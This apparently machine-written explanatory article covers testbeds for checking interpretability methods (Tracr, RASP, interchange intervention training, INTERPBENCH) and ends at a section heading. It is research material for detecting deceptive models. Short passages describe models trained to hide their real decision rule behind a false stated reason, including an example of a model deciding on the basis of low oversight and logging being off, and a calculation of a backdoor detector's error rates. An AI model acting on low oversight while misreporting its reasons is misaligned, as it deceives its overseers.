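# Testing interpretability methods on neural networks whose mechanism is known

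## What is a known-mechanism testbed, and why would anyone need one?

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network computes its output. Engineers choose the network's architecture, data and training objective, but an optimiser sets its millions or billions of numerical weights, so nobody writes down the resulting computation. An interpretability method takes the trained network and produces an explanation of some part of it, such as a list of the components that matter for a task. A known-mechanism testbed is a network, or a set of artificial activations, whose makers fixed part of the true mechanism in advance. Researchers run a method on the testbed and compare the method's explanation with what the makers put there.

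Ordinary networks have no such answer key. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tracr* that when nobody knows what algorithm a network has learned, it is unclear whether an interpretation of it has succeeded. Careful work does not remove this difficulty. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes three teams' work on small networks trained on group operations, the algebra of combining things like rotations and reflections. All three teams studied the networks in detail, but none had a known algorithm to check their account against. The first team published an account of the learned algorithm in 2023. The second argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered another. In 2025 the third found both accounts incomplete and proposed a broader one.

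### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream h after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

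where h′_ℓ is the stream once the attention part of the layer has made its addition. Because layers only add, the final vector is the sum of the initial token vector and every component's contribution, and a researcher can take the sum apart.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions available to it and adds a weighted mix of information from them. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by another matrix. An MLP layer could turn "this token is 7" into "this token is an odd number", but an attention head is needed to carry the information that a 7 occurred to the last word of a sentence, five words later.

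A network's activations are the numbers it computes on a given input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually modelled as a direction in the space of activations. In the classic example, the word vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", as if one direction represented gender.

A network can hold more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is known as superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When features were absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring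 directions are then 72 degrees apart, so full activity in one feature registers as activity of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) in each neighbour. This interference does little harm when features rarely occur together. However, superposition means that a single neuron may respond to several unrelated features. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, are a popular attempt to separate the features.

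### Circuits, interventions and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular computation. Barez and colleagues describe a small one from a two-layer transformer without MLP layers. The input is A B C A B, and the network should continue the pattern with C. An attention head in the first layer copies each token's identity into the next position, so the position of C now records that B came before it. At the final B, a head in the second layer gives most of its attention weight to that position and raises the score of C, the token there. The two heads and the connection between them form the circuit.

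Attention weights alone are weak evidence for such an explanation, so researchers intervene on the network's activations. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) defines an interchange intervention, also called resample ablation, as running the network on a base input while replacing some internal activation with the value it would have on a different, source input. For example, suppose the base is A B C A B, the source is A D C A D, and the experimenter replaces the output of the first-layer head. The activation at C now indicates that the previous token was D, so the second-layer head finds no match for the final B, and the network should no longer predict C. The same replacement on a head outside the circuit should change nothing. Some experimenters instead use zeros or an average over many inputs as the replacement, and this choice can change the conclusion.

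Faithfulness turns this test around. The experimenter replaces everything outside the circuit, leaves the circuit running, and measures how well the full model's output survives. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, score a circuit S by

F(S) = −E_x [ D_KL( p_M(·|x) ‖ p_S(·|x) ) ].

Here p_M is the full model's probability distribution over outputs for input x, p_S is the circuit's, and E_x is the average over inputs. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different, so a perfect circuit scores 0 and every other circuit scores below 0. Usage of "faithful" varies, and Barez and colleagues also require the circuit to be necessary, meaning that the behaviour degrades when the circuit is removed.

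### Matching the output and recovering the mechanism

Recovery is the degree to which a method's report matches the network's actual mechanism. Faithfulness does not guarantee recovery. For example, a program that sorts a list by swapping neighbouring items returns the same output as one that merges sorted halves. A description of the merging program would correctly predict the swapping program's output but give a false account of how it works.

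*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that, on a single input, a circuit of ten edges (connections between components) may happen to give exactly the full model's answer while computing a quite different function. A larger circuit that is closer to the full model overall may be further off on that input. Averaging over many inputs helps, but a model may still contain two different circuits that are both faithful across a whole task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this circuit non-uniqueness. When it happens, we can't tell from the faithfulness score alone whether the network uses one circuit, the other, or both.

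A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reproduce activations fairly well and still miss the features they were built from. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of three SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known feature directions. The SAEs accounted for 67 to 73% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the true directions.

Faithfulness can even mislead about behaviour. Geng and colleagues took small transformers with known circuits, built by Gupta and colleagues, and compared the reference circuit (the one the makers specified as the true mechanism) with altered circuits of the same size. They counted a circuit as worse if it agreed less often with the full model's answers. On one task, when activations outside the circuit were set to zero, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 71.7% of the pairs. In those pairs, its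 agreement on unseen inputs was lower by 61 percentage points on average. When the activations were resampled instead, the rate was 1.1%, though part of that improvement is built in, because agreement was also measured with resampling. Agreement with the model's answers doesn't measure overlap with the reference circuit, which is what recovery requires.

### What calibration adds

Plausibility is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained some language models to follow one hidden rule and give a different one as their reason. In their illustration, a model answers "yes" because oversight is low, logging is off and estimated risk is above 70, but its stated reason is an unauthorised user, a complex request and a low trust score. The stated reason is fluent and specific, yet it uses none of the fields in the true rule. An interpretability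 tool can also produce an explanation that is persuasive but wrong.

Calibration means measuring how often a method is right and wrong on known cases, so that researchers can judge how much to trust its results on unknown ones. Gupta and colleagues propose a similar standard, writing that a protocol for checking circuits is valid if it distinguishes true circuits from false ones in practice. Calibration evaluates the method itself rather than the plausibility or predictive success of a single explanation, and it requires a set of cases with known answers.

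Suppose a detector flags 90% of models that contain a backdoor (a hidden rule that changes the model's behaviour when a trigger appears) and 10% of clean ones. If half the models in a testbed have backdoors, nine in ten flagged models will have one. With the same error rates, that falls to about one in twelve among ordinary models if only one in a hundred of them has a backdoor. To interpret the detector's results on other models, we therefore need its error rates from the testbed, some idea of how common backdoors are among those models, and some reason to think the error rates stay the same.

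The cases must also be known, and the literature is sometimes loose about this. A much-studied example is indirect object identification. Given "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to", the model should continue with "Ann". Researchers reconstructed a circuit for this task by hand in GPT-2, an early language model. *MechRL* (2026) treats such published circuits as ground truth because people found them independently of the automated method under test. Independence makes a shared mistake less likely, but it only provides agreement between two investigations, either of which might be wrong. Gupta and colleagues say there is no ground truth for this circuit. Geng and colleagues measured 99% agreement between the circuit's answers and the full model's on unseen prompts, but the circuit is still a hypothesis, though a well-supported one, about a network that nobody designed.

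### Four kinds of testbed

Testbeds differ in how much their makers know about the mechanism, and makers of compiled networks know the most. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues, turns a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so its users know every weight and its purpose. But the resulting networks are unusual, and Gupta and colleagues object that most of their weights and activations are zero and that none of their features are in superposition.

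Less is known about the mechanism of networks trained to a specification. Researchers choose a circuit, assign each of its steps to particular components, and train the network until swapping activations in those components has the effect the circuit predicts and swapping them elsewhere has no effect. Gupta and colleagues produced 86 transformers this way. They know which components carry out each step, but the weights inside those components were set by gradient descent, the ordinary training procedure.

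Synthetic features come without a trained network to explain. The makers generate a set of directions and create each activation by adding up a few of them. The test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used 100-dimensional activations, with about 20 of the 3,200 features active in each. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) adds correlations and hierarchies among the features to make the data more realistic. The makers know every direction and when it is active, but there is no circuit to find because nothing computes with these features.

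Planted behaviours are on the lowest rung. A model organism is a language model trained to show a chosen behaviour so that researchers can test methods for finding it. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 model organisms from a two-billion-parameter model, training each to answer yes or no according to a randomly drawn decision tree that uses one to four of ten input fields. They know which fields and thresholds decide the answer, and they kept only models that followed the rule with more than 95% accuracy. They explicitly do not claim that the network stores its policy as a decision tree.

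| Kind of testbed | What the makers know | What they do not know | Claims they can mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled from a program | Every weight | Nothing about the mechanism | Any claim about the computation |
| Trained to a specification | The circuit | How the weights inside each component do its step | Claims about components and connections |
| Synthetic features | The feature directions and when each is active | Nothing about the data, but there is no computation to know | Claims about features |
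| Planted behaviour | The rule that the behaviour follows | Where and how the network carries out the rule | Claims about what decides the output |

Researchers can use a testbed to check a claim only about the parts of the mechanism they already know. In the decision-tree models, they can check whether a method identified the input fields the rule uses, but not whether it found the attention head where the rule is located. Testbeds tend to be less realistic when more of their mechanism is known. The model organisms whose mechanisms are least known start from full language models, while compiled networks are unlike anything training produces.

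### Two questions about every result

When a compiler builds a network, the stated mechanism is correct by construction. Training doesn't guarantee this, because a network may pass its makers' tests and still compute in some other way. Gupta and colleagues checked their networks with interventions they had not used in training. When they replaced activations with averages, only components inside the circuit affected the output. When they used zeros instead, some components outside it did too. They allow that their circuits may be "not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zeros an unreliable test. Researchers who plant a behaviour in a network can know its rule exactly and still know nothing about the mechanism that produces it.

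There is already reason to doubt that a method that does well on a testbed will do well on other models. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained model organisms in several ways and found that how well interpretability methods worked depended strongly on the training objective, the behaviour, the architecture and how the training data were generated. Large differences remained after they allowed for how strongly each model showed the behaviour. A method may therefore do well because of how researchers trained the behaviour into the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that an organism should show the behaviour reliably and also stay about as capable as the model it came from, since otherwise we can learn little from it about capable models trained in the ordinary way.

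If a method fails on a testbed, we can conclude that it will fail on larger networks only if the testbed is easier in every respect that matters to the method. Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that can't find the circuit in a small, clean network won't find it in a large one. Zhong and colleagues reason similarly about their decision trees. But Gupta and colleagues also found that their networks had unusually small gradients (which measure how the output responds to small internal changes), possibly because of how they trained them, and they suggest this as a reason some gradient-based methods did badly. A method could therefore fail on their benchmark for a reason that is absent from ordinary models.

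## How does a compiler turn a program into a transformer?

A compiler normally translates a program into instructions for a processor, but Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, translates it into transformer weights. This only works if the programming language is limited to operations that attention heads and MLP layers can perform. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) had already designed such a language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), in *Thinking Like Transformers*. They used RASP programs to work out how many layers and heads a task needs. They then trained transformers to imitate the programs, whereas Tracr writes the weights directly, without training.

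### RASP

A RASP program has two types of variable. A sequence operator, or s-op, takes an input and returns a sequence of the same length. A selector returns a square matrix of zeros and ones. Programs start from the built-in s-ops `tokens`, which returns the input itself, and `indices`, which returns the positions, counting from 0. On the input "xacx", `tokens` is [x, a, c, x] and `indices` is [0, 1, 2, 3].

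Elementwise operations compute a new value at each position from the values already there. For example, `tokens == "x"` gives [1, 0, 0, 1] on "xacx", where 1 means true. These operations correspond to MLP layers, which also treat each position separately.

Moving information between positions takes a pair of operations, `select` and `aggregate`, which together correspond to an attention head. `select` creates a selector by comparing two sequences, the keys and the queries. The entry in row i and column j of its matrix is 1 if the key at position j and the query at position i meet a stated condition. For four tokens, `select(indices, indices, <=)` gives

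| | j = 0 | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| i = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| i = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| i = 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

so each position selects itself and everything before it. `aggregate` takes this matrix and another sequence, and averages the selected values in each row. With the sequence [1, 0, 0, 1], the top row selects only the first value and gives 1. The next row averages 1 and 0 to give 1/2, the third averages 1, 0 and 0 to give 1/3, and the last averages all four to give 1/2.

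That calculation is a complete program, which Lindner and colleagues call `frac_prevs`:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

At each position it returns the fraction of tokens so far, including the current one, that are "x".

Another important RASP operation, `selector_width`, counts the ones in each row of a selection matrix. If every token selects all tokens identical to itself, the widths on "hello" are [1, 1, 2, 2, 1], the number of times each letter occurs.

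RASP leaves out whatever a standard transformer can't do. For instance, a program can't contain a loop that runs longer on some inputs than on others, because the number of layers is fixed. RASP also leaves out some things that transformers can do. A trained attention head can give positions unequal weights, but a RASP selector either includes a position or excludes it, and all included positions count equally.

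### The six steps

Tracr first traces the program to build a graph of which operations depend on which. The graph starts at `tokens` and `indices` and ends at the program's output. In `frac_prevs`, for example, the averaging depends on `is_x`, which depends on `tokens`.

Tracr then lists the values that each s-op could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite. If inputs have at most three tokens, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. The compiler needs these lists to store the s-ops. It gives a categorical variable one dimension for each possible value, and puts a 1 in the dimension for the current value and a 0 in the others (a one-hot encoding). It gives a numerical variable a single dimension, which holds its value. The programmer chooses between the two encodings, and categorical is the default.

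In the third step, Tracr translates each operation separately into a piece of a transformer. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks. When the inputs and outputs are categorical, the block is a lookup table. When they are numerical, its first layer sorts the input into narrow ranges and its second layer supplies an output for each range. A selector becomes a matrix W_QK, which scores how strongly each position should attend to each other position, and the matching `aggregate` becomes a matrix W_OV, which determines what information the head copies and where the head writes it.

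A transformer passes the scores through a softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides each result by their total. If a selected position scored 1 and an unselected one scored 0, the softmax would give them about 73% and 27% of the attention. Tracr multiplies the scores by 100 so that the unselected position gets practically nothing. Softmax weights also have to add up to 1, so a head must attend to something even when a RASP selector chooses no position. Tracr therefore requires a special token at the beginning of every sequence. It can give this token a score halfway between selected and unselected, so that the token receives the attention only if nothing else is selected.

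`selector_width` uses the same token differently. Tracr makes the head always attend to this token, with the same weight as each selected position. If a selector chooses w positions, the token gets a share x = 1/(1 + w) of the attention. The head outputs x, and the next MLP layer computes w = 1/x − 1.

The fourth step assigns the blocks to layers. An operation has to come after everything it depends on, and attention and MLP blocks have to alternate. Finding the smallest network that meets these conditions is a hard optimisation problem, so Tracr uses rules of thumb. The network it returns is correct but sometimes has more layers than it needs.

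Fifth, Tracr lays out the residual stream. Every s-op gets its own set of dimensions, at right angles to those of every other s-op, and keeps them through the whole network even if only one layer uses it. So far the compiler has worked in Craft, an intermediate language in which every dimension has a label. Sixth, Tracr turns the Craft description into ordinary weight matrices. It merges blocks that run in parallel, splits W_QK into separate query and key matrices and W_OV into value and output matrices, and adjusts their shapes to fit a standard transformer.

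### Running `frac_prevs` on "xacx"

The compiled `frac_prevs` network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve of them hold the input embeddings, which consist of one-hot encodings of the token and its position, plus a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, and both start at zero.

The network has two attention layers and two MLP layers, but only two of the four do anything. Tracr's architecture always begins with attention, and no attention is needed until `is_x` exists, so the first attention layer leaves the stream unchanged. The first MLP layer looks up the token at each position and writes 1 into the `is_x` dimension wherever it is "x". The second attention layer then carries out the `select` and `aggregate` operations:

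| Position | Token | `is_x` | Attention goes to positions | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 |

At position 2, for example, the head attends equally to the three positions so far. Their `is_x` values are 1, 0 and 0, so it writes their average, 1/3. The last MLP layer does nothing, and the network's output is the value in the `frac_prevs` dimension.

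An interpretability method applied to this network should therefore show that the first MLP layer detects "x", the second attention layer averages the result, and the other two layers are irrelevant.

### Compressing the networks

Trained networks seldom give each variable its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by squeezing the residual stream from D dimensions into a smaller number d, which forces variables to overlap. They used a single D × d matrix W. The network applies W whenever a layer writes to the stream and the transpose of W whenever a layer reads from it. They froze all the compiled weights and trained only W, to minimise

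E_x [ L_out(W, x) + L_layer(W, x) ].

L_out penalises differences between the compressed network's final output and the original's. L_layer is the sum of squared differences between the two networks' outputs at every layer, and is meant to make the compressed network compute its answer in the same way as the original.

For `frac_prevs`, they could reduce the stream from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of performance. In a version with 8 dimensions, W had learned to represent the input dimension for "x" and the variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly in separate dimensions. It had dropped the dimensions for "a", "b" and "c", which the program never has to distinguish. The position encodings overlapped, as expected from the toy models of superposition, since only one is active at a time. The variable `is_x` also overlapped somewhat with the input dimension for "x", which carries nearly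 the same information.

The result was different for `sort_unique`, a program that sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, the program counts how many others are smaller and stores the count, which gives the number's place in the sorted list, as `target_pos`. An attention head then moves each number to its place. After compression, the network still sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's, which would be 1 if they pointed in the same direction, stayed around 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to `target_pos`. The compiled network stores it as a one-hot code, while the compressed network seems to store it as a number along a single dimension.

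This happened even though L_layer penalised such departures with the same weight as errors in the output. Lindner and colleagues call it a setback, because the compiler's labels no longer describe the network exactly. The compressed network probably still works out a target position and then moves each number there, so a method that reports those two steps may well be right, but a claim about which direction represents "third place" can't be checked against the original program.

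### How compiled networks differ from trained ones

Without compression, the answer key is exact, but the networks are unusual. Most of their weights are zero, they have no superposition, and they lack layer normalisation, the rescaling step that standard transformers apply to the residual stream. Each variable also lies along its own axes, so a researcher could often read the mechanism from the activations, and an interpretability tool could do well by exploiting this alignment. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the axes if that is a concern.

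The computations are also unusual, because each network performs one small task and returns a definite answer. A language model produces probabilities for the next token, and many of its components only slightly raise or lower those probabilities, which RASP cannot express. Lindner and colleagues think a better compiler could fix many of these problems, but they don't expect anyone to compile a full language model. They recommend treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method. Other researchers have since retrained Tracr networks so that their weights look more like those of trained networks, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes.

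### More programs, and programs recovered from weights

Testing a method properly takes many networks, and RASP programs are slow to write. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried to get language models to write programs for 121 simple algorithms. They accepted a program only if it ran without errors, passed Tracr's validator, compiled, and gave the right output on 1,000 test inputs both as a program and as a compiled transformer. GPT-4 produced 49 correct programs, and they wrote the rest by hand. Most of the 121 programs use between 3 and 10 RASP operations, though the longest uses 43. The largest network has 2.7 million parameters.

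Thurnherr and Scheurer then used 101 of the algorithms to test language models. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, solved 57 with five attempts at each, mostly the easy ones. It solved 96% when it could write in Python, so the difficulty was writing in RASP. The models tested were from 2024, and the researchers expected later ones to do better.

They recommend TracrBench for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them, since a method designed around such sparse weights might not work on other networks. They also argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should work on Tracr's too, though Lindner and colleagues point out that such a method might rely on a property that compiled networks lack.

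A compiler can also generate training data for a decompiler, which recovers a program from a network's weights. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) compiled about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, then trained a transformer to take a network's weight matrices as input and write out the RASP program. On 1,000 new networks, it reproduced the original program exactly in 26% of cases, or 30% when given the correct preceding code at each step. In 73% of cases, its program gave the same outputs as the original.

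Part of the gap between 26% and 73% is harmless. In one example the decompiler produced "x if x is positive, otherwise 0" where the original had the absolute value of x, which is equivalent here because x was never negative. Different programs can also compile to the same weights, and then no decompiler could tell which was the original. But functional equivalence is a lenient standard on this dataset, because about 60% of the programs in a sample gave the same outputs as at least one other. Thurnherr and Riesen also note that their decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles, and that weights learned through training look very different from the compiled weights the decompiler was trained on.

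A compiler can produce networks that give the same output through different mechanisms. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) does this with two RASP programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". One program uses a single joint rule for both letters, while the other checks separately whether the previous token is "a" and whether the current one is "b", then combines the results. The networks compiled from them with Tracr agreed at all 98 positions across every sequence of up to four letters. Because their outputs match, the two networks can be used to test whether an interpretability method recovers the mechanism.

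### Compilers after Tracr

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a language and compiler that remove two of Tracr's restrictions. ALTA programs can contain loops, because the compiled network applies the same layer repeatedly until a stopping condition is met. One program determines whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. Each pass updates one more position to show whether the count so far is odd (1) or even (0), so [1, 0, 1] becomes [1, 1, 0] after two passes, and the final 0 means the total is even.

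ALTA also avoids the huge lookup tables that Tracr needs for functions of several variables. Suppose an MLP layer has to check whether a string of N characters, each with K possible values, is one of V known words. A full table would have K^N entries, but ALTA stores only V rules, one for each word. This allowed Shaw and colleagues to compile a program for SCAN, a benchmark that involves translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than 10^60 possible combinations, yet the MLP layers need fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions.

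ALTA's networks still have no layer normalisation and use all-or-nothing attention. Shaw and colleagues warn that these networks may not resemble trained ones, and their experiments support this. When they trained transformers on the odd-or-even task in the ordinary way, the networks failed on sequences with more ones than they had seen in training. A program that counts all the ones and looks up the answer would fail in this way if it had learned only the counts in its training data, but the looping program would not. Training didn't find the looping algorithm even though some of the architectures could represent it.

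Several other compilers now exist. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) presents a compiler for a language modelled on rule systems used in cognitive science. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) comes with code that converts a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, into a transformer that simulates it by writing out intermediate steps.

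Compiled mechanisms can also go inside a pretrained language model. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a language model to reproduce a Tracr network's internal representations. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, describe an earlier project, Qwenputer, that compiled a simple computer processor into extra layers of Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model. Their own system compiles a small story generator into 40 extra layers in front of a smaller Qwen model. In the runs they tested, the compiled layers produced exactly the same characters as the stand-alone generator. However, the generator is itself a trained network. Its makers know every weight and arithmetic operation but not how it decides what comes next in a story, so it would be a poor reference for checking interpretability methods.

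The newest approach replaces the compiler with language-model agents. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to write a transformer's weights in code and forbade training. The agents reached 100% accuracy on all 13 algorithmic tasks, usually by implementing a textbook method. For example, to find the greatest common divisor, a block of three units repeatedly replaces a pair of numbers with the smaller number and their difference. The agents also wrote a sentiment classifier for sentences, which would be awkward to write in RASP. It uses 1,515 handwritten word patterns and a rule for negation.

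Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, studied networks that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote in a single reply without tools. One network plays the video game Breakout. The researchers gave two language models this network's weights and the rules of the game, but did not let them run the network, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both models also described the same mechanism, which matched Astra's description of its design: two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

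Goworek and colleagues suggest that such networks could provide more varied and realistic test cases than Tracr, but add that someone would have to show that they are relevant to trained networks. The Breakout network has the same peculiarities as Tracr's networks, in that only about 4% of its weights are nonzero and it has units that act as on/off switches. Astra also did poorly on a task with no obvious program. Its networks for recognising handwritten digits were about 50% accurate, whereas simply matching each image to the most similar average digit is 82% accurate. The mechanism is also known with less certainty than in a compiled network, because researchers have to check the language model's description of the weights it wrote.

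## Can a network be trained to carry a circuit chosen in advance?

Ordinary training optimizes a network to give the right answers but doesn't specify how it should compute them. To specify that too, researchers can choose a program and train the network so that when they change certain activations, its output changes as the program's would if they changed the corresponding variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced this technique, interchange intervention training (IIT), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. They wanted to improve networks rather than build testbeds. In one of their tasks, an image shows four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three the network should read. They used IIT to train an image network to follow this rule. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose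 Prediction* (2025) uses the technique to train networks that predict glucose levels in people with type 1 diabetes. Gupta and colleagues adapted IIT to produce networks with known circuits.

### Interchange intervention training

IIT needs a program with named intermediate variables, a network, and a map Π that assigns each variable to some part of the network, such as an attention head. At each training step, the researcher picks two inputs, a base b and a source s, and a variable V. Both the program and the network then run on b, except that V, and the part of the network assigned to it, take the values they have on s. The program's output serves as the right answer for the network. Summed over pairs of inputs, the loss is

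L_IIT = Σ_(b,s) Loss( IntInv(M_H, b, s, V), IntInv(M_L, b, s, Π(V)) ).

M_H is the program (the high-level model), M_L is the network (the low-level model), and IntInv is the output after the interchange intervention. Loss is an ordinary measure of error, such as cross-entropy.

Geiger and colleagues give a tiny example in which a network should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are true. The program stores the first input as V₁ and the second as V₂, then checks whether both are true. The network has two hidden units, h₁ for V₁ and h₂ for V₂. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it starts as

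h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂
score = h₁ + h₂ − 1,

and it answers "true" if the score is above zero. It is already right on all four possible inputs. The score is 0.05 when both inputs are true and at most −0.45 otherwise.

When V₁ is swapped from the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 1), V₁ becomes 1 in the program. V₂ is already 1, so the output is "true". In the network, h₁ takes its source value of 0.45 while h₂ keeps its base value of 0.5. The score is −0.05, so the network wrongly answers "false". No ordinary input produces this pair of hidden values, so training on inputs and answers alone would not have exposed the error.

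Gradient descent then corrects the weights. The weight from x₁ to h₁ rises from 0.45 to 0.5012, the weight from x₂ to h₂ rises from 0.5 to 0.5512, and the constant moves from −1 to −0.9488. The two output weights also rise slightly from 1. With the same swap, the score is now about 0.13, so the network outputs "true".

There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, making 32 possible interventions. Before the update, the network matched the program on 26 of them, so its interchange intervention accuracy was 81.25%. Afterwards it matched on all 32, and its answers to the four ordinary inputs were unchanged.

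### What the loss misses

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the IIT loss is zero, the program is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that every swap of a mapped variable has the same effect in both. But the loss doesn't test the parts of the network that the map leaves out. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-node network that should compute 3x + 2, where only one node belongs to the circuit. The network can have perfect accuracy, and the mapped node can respond correctly to every swap, while the other two nodes still affect the output.

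Suppose the mapped node computes 3x + 2, one unmapped node computes x, another computes −x, and the network adds all three. The last two cancel, so the output is always correct. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, swapping in the mapped node's source value gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which matches the program. Swapping in the source value of the node that computes x instead gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, when the output should have stayed at 5. IIT never makes this second swap, so its loss is zero.

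This is a serious flaw in a testbed. If a circuit-discovery method correctly reported that the node computing x affects the output, that finding would be scored as an error against the answer key.

### Strict IIT

Gupta and colleagues' remedy, Strict IIT, also swaps unmapped components and penalises the network if its answer changes. The added strictness loss is

L_strict = Σ_(b,s) Loss( y_b, IntInv(M_L, b, s, V_L) ),

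where y_b is the correct output for the base input and V_L is a component that the map leaves out. A third term, the behaviour loss, compares the network's ordinary output with the correct one. In a later retrospective, Gupta mentions two alternatives that the team tried: freezing the weights outside the circuit and stopping gradients from flowing there. Neither worked as well. He suggests that, because the networks were small and started from random weights, unused components kept adding noise to dimensions that the circuit needed.

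The strictness loss penalizes the network when an unmapped component passes on information that varies with the input and affects the answer. It would catch the cancelling nodes in the example above. But an unmapped component can still make a constant contribution. If the mapped node computed 3x and another node always added the 2, every swap would still give the right result, because the 2 is the same on both inputs. The answer key would then be slightly wrong about where the network computes 3x + 2.

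The loss also applies only to inputs from the task, so an unmapped component that does nothing on those inputs might do something on others. The map is no more detailed than whole components, so a head could do its job through which positions it attends to, what information it copies from them, or both.

### How Gupta and colleagues built INTERPBENCH

Of the 86 networks in INTERPBENCH, 85 carry circuits from Tracr programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. For each program, Gupta and colleagues used the compiled transformer as the high-level model and trained a new transformer to match it layer by layer. Tracr usually needs one or two attention heads per layer, but they gave the new networks up to four so that some heads would lie outside the circuit. They then assigned each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network.

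Their evaluation uses 16 of these networks, which they trained until interchange intervention accuracy and strict interchange intervention accuracy both reached 100% on held-out inputs. The strict score is the percentage of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. The tasks include spotting spam by keywords, removing repeated tokens and `frac_prevs`. Training usually took one to eight hours on one graphics processor.

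Raising one of the two scores can lower the other. In a test on four tasks, the best results came from giving the strictness loss half the weight of the other two losses. A smaller weight lowered the strict score, and a larger one lowered the ordinary intervention score.

The 86th network performs indirect object identification, using a simplified version of the circuit that researchers reconstructed in GPT-2. One step finds the position of the repeated name, the next passes that name on, and the last raises the scores of all other names. Gupta and colleagues assigned each step to a whole layer of a six-layer transformer.

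They added 69 of the networks after the evaluation, and many of these miss 100% on the intervention scores, typically by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Many of the added tasks are also very simple. Squaring each number or taking its cosine, for example, doesn't require moving information between positions, so the circuit has little structure to discover. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks*, reviewed the 17 networks that were public at the time. They judged that some did not work as intended and others were "pure memorization", and considered five of the tasks the most robust.

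Researchers can also use the link between network and program to label individual components. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) traces 163 components in 84 of the circuits back to the RASP variables they implement. These labels let researchers check descriptions of what a component does as well as claims that it matters.

### Checking the answer key

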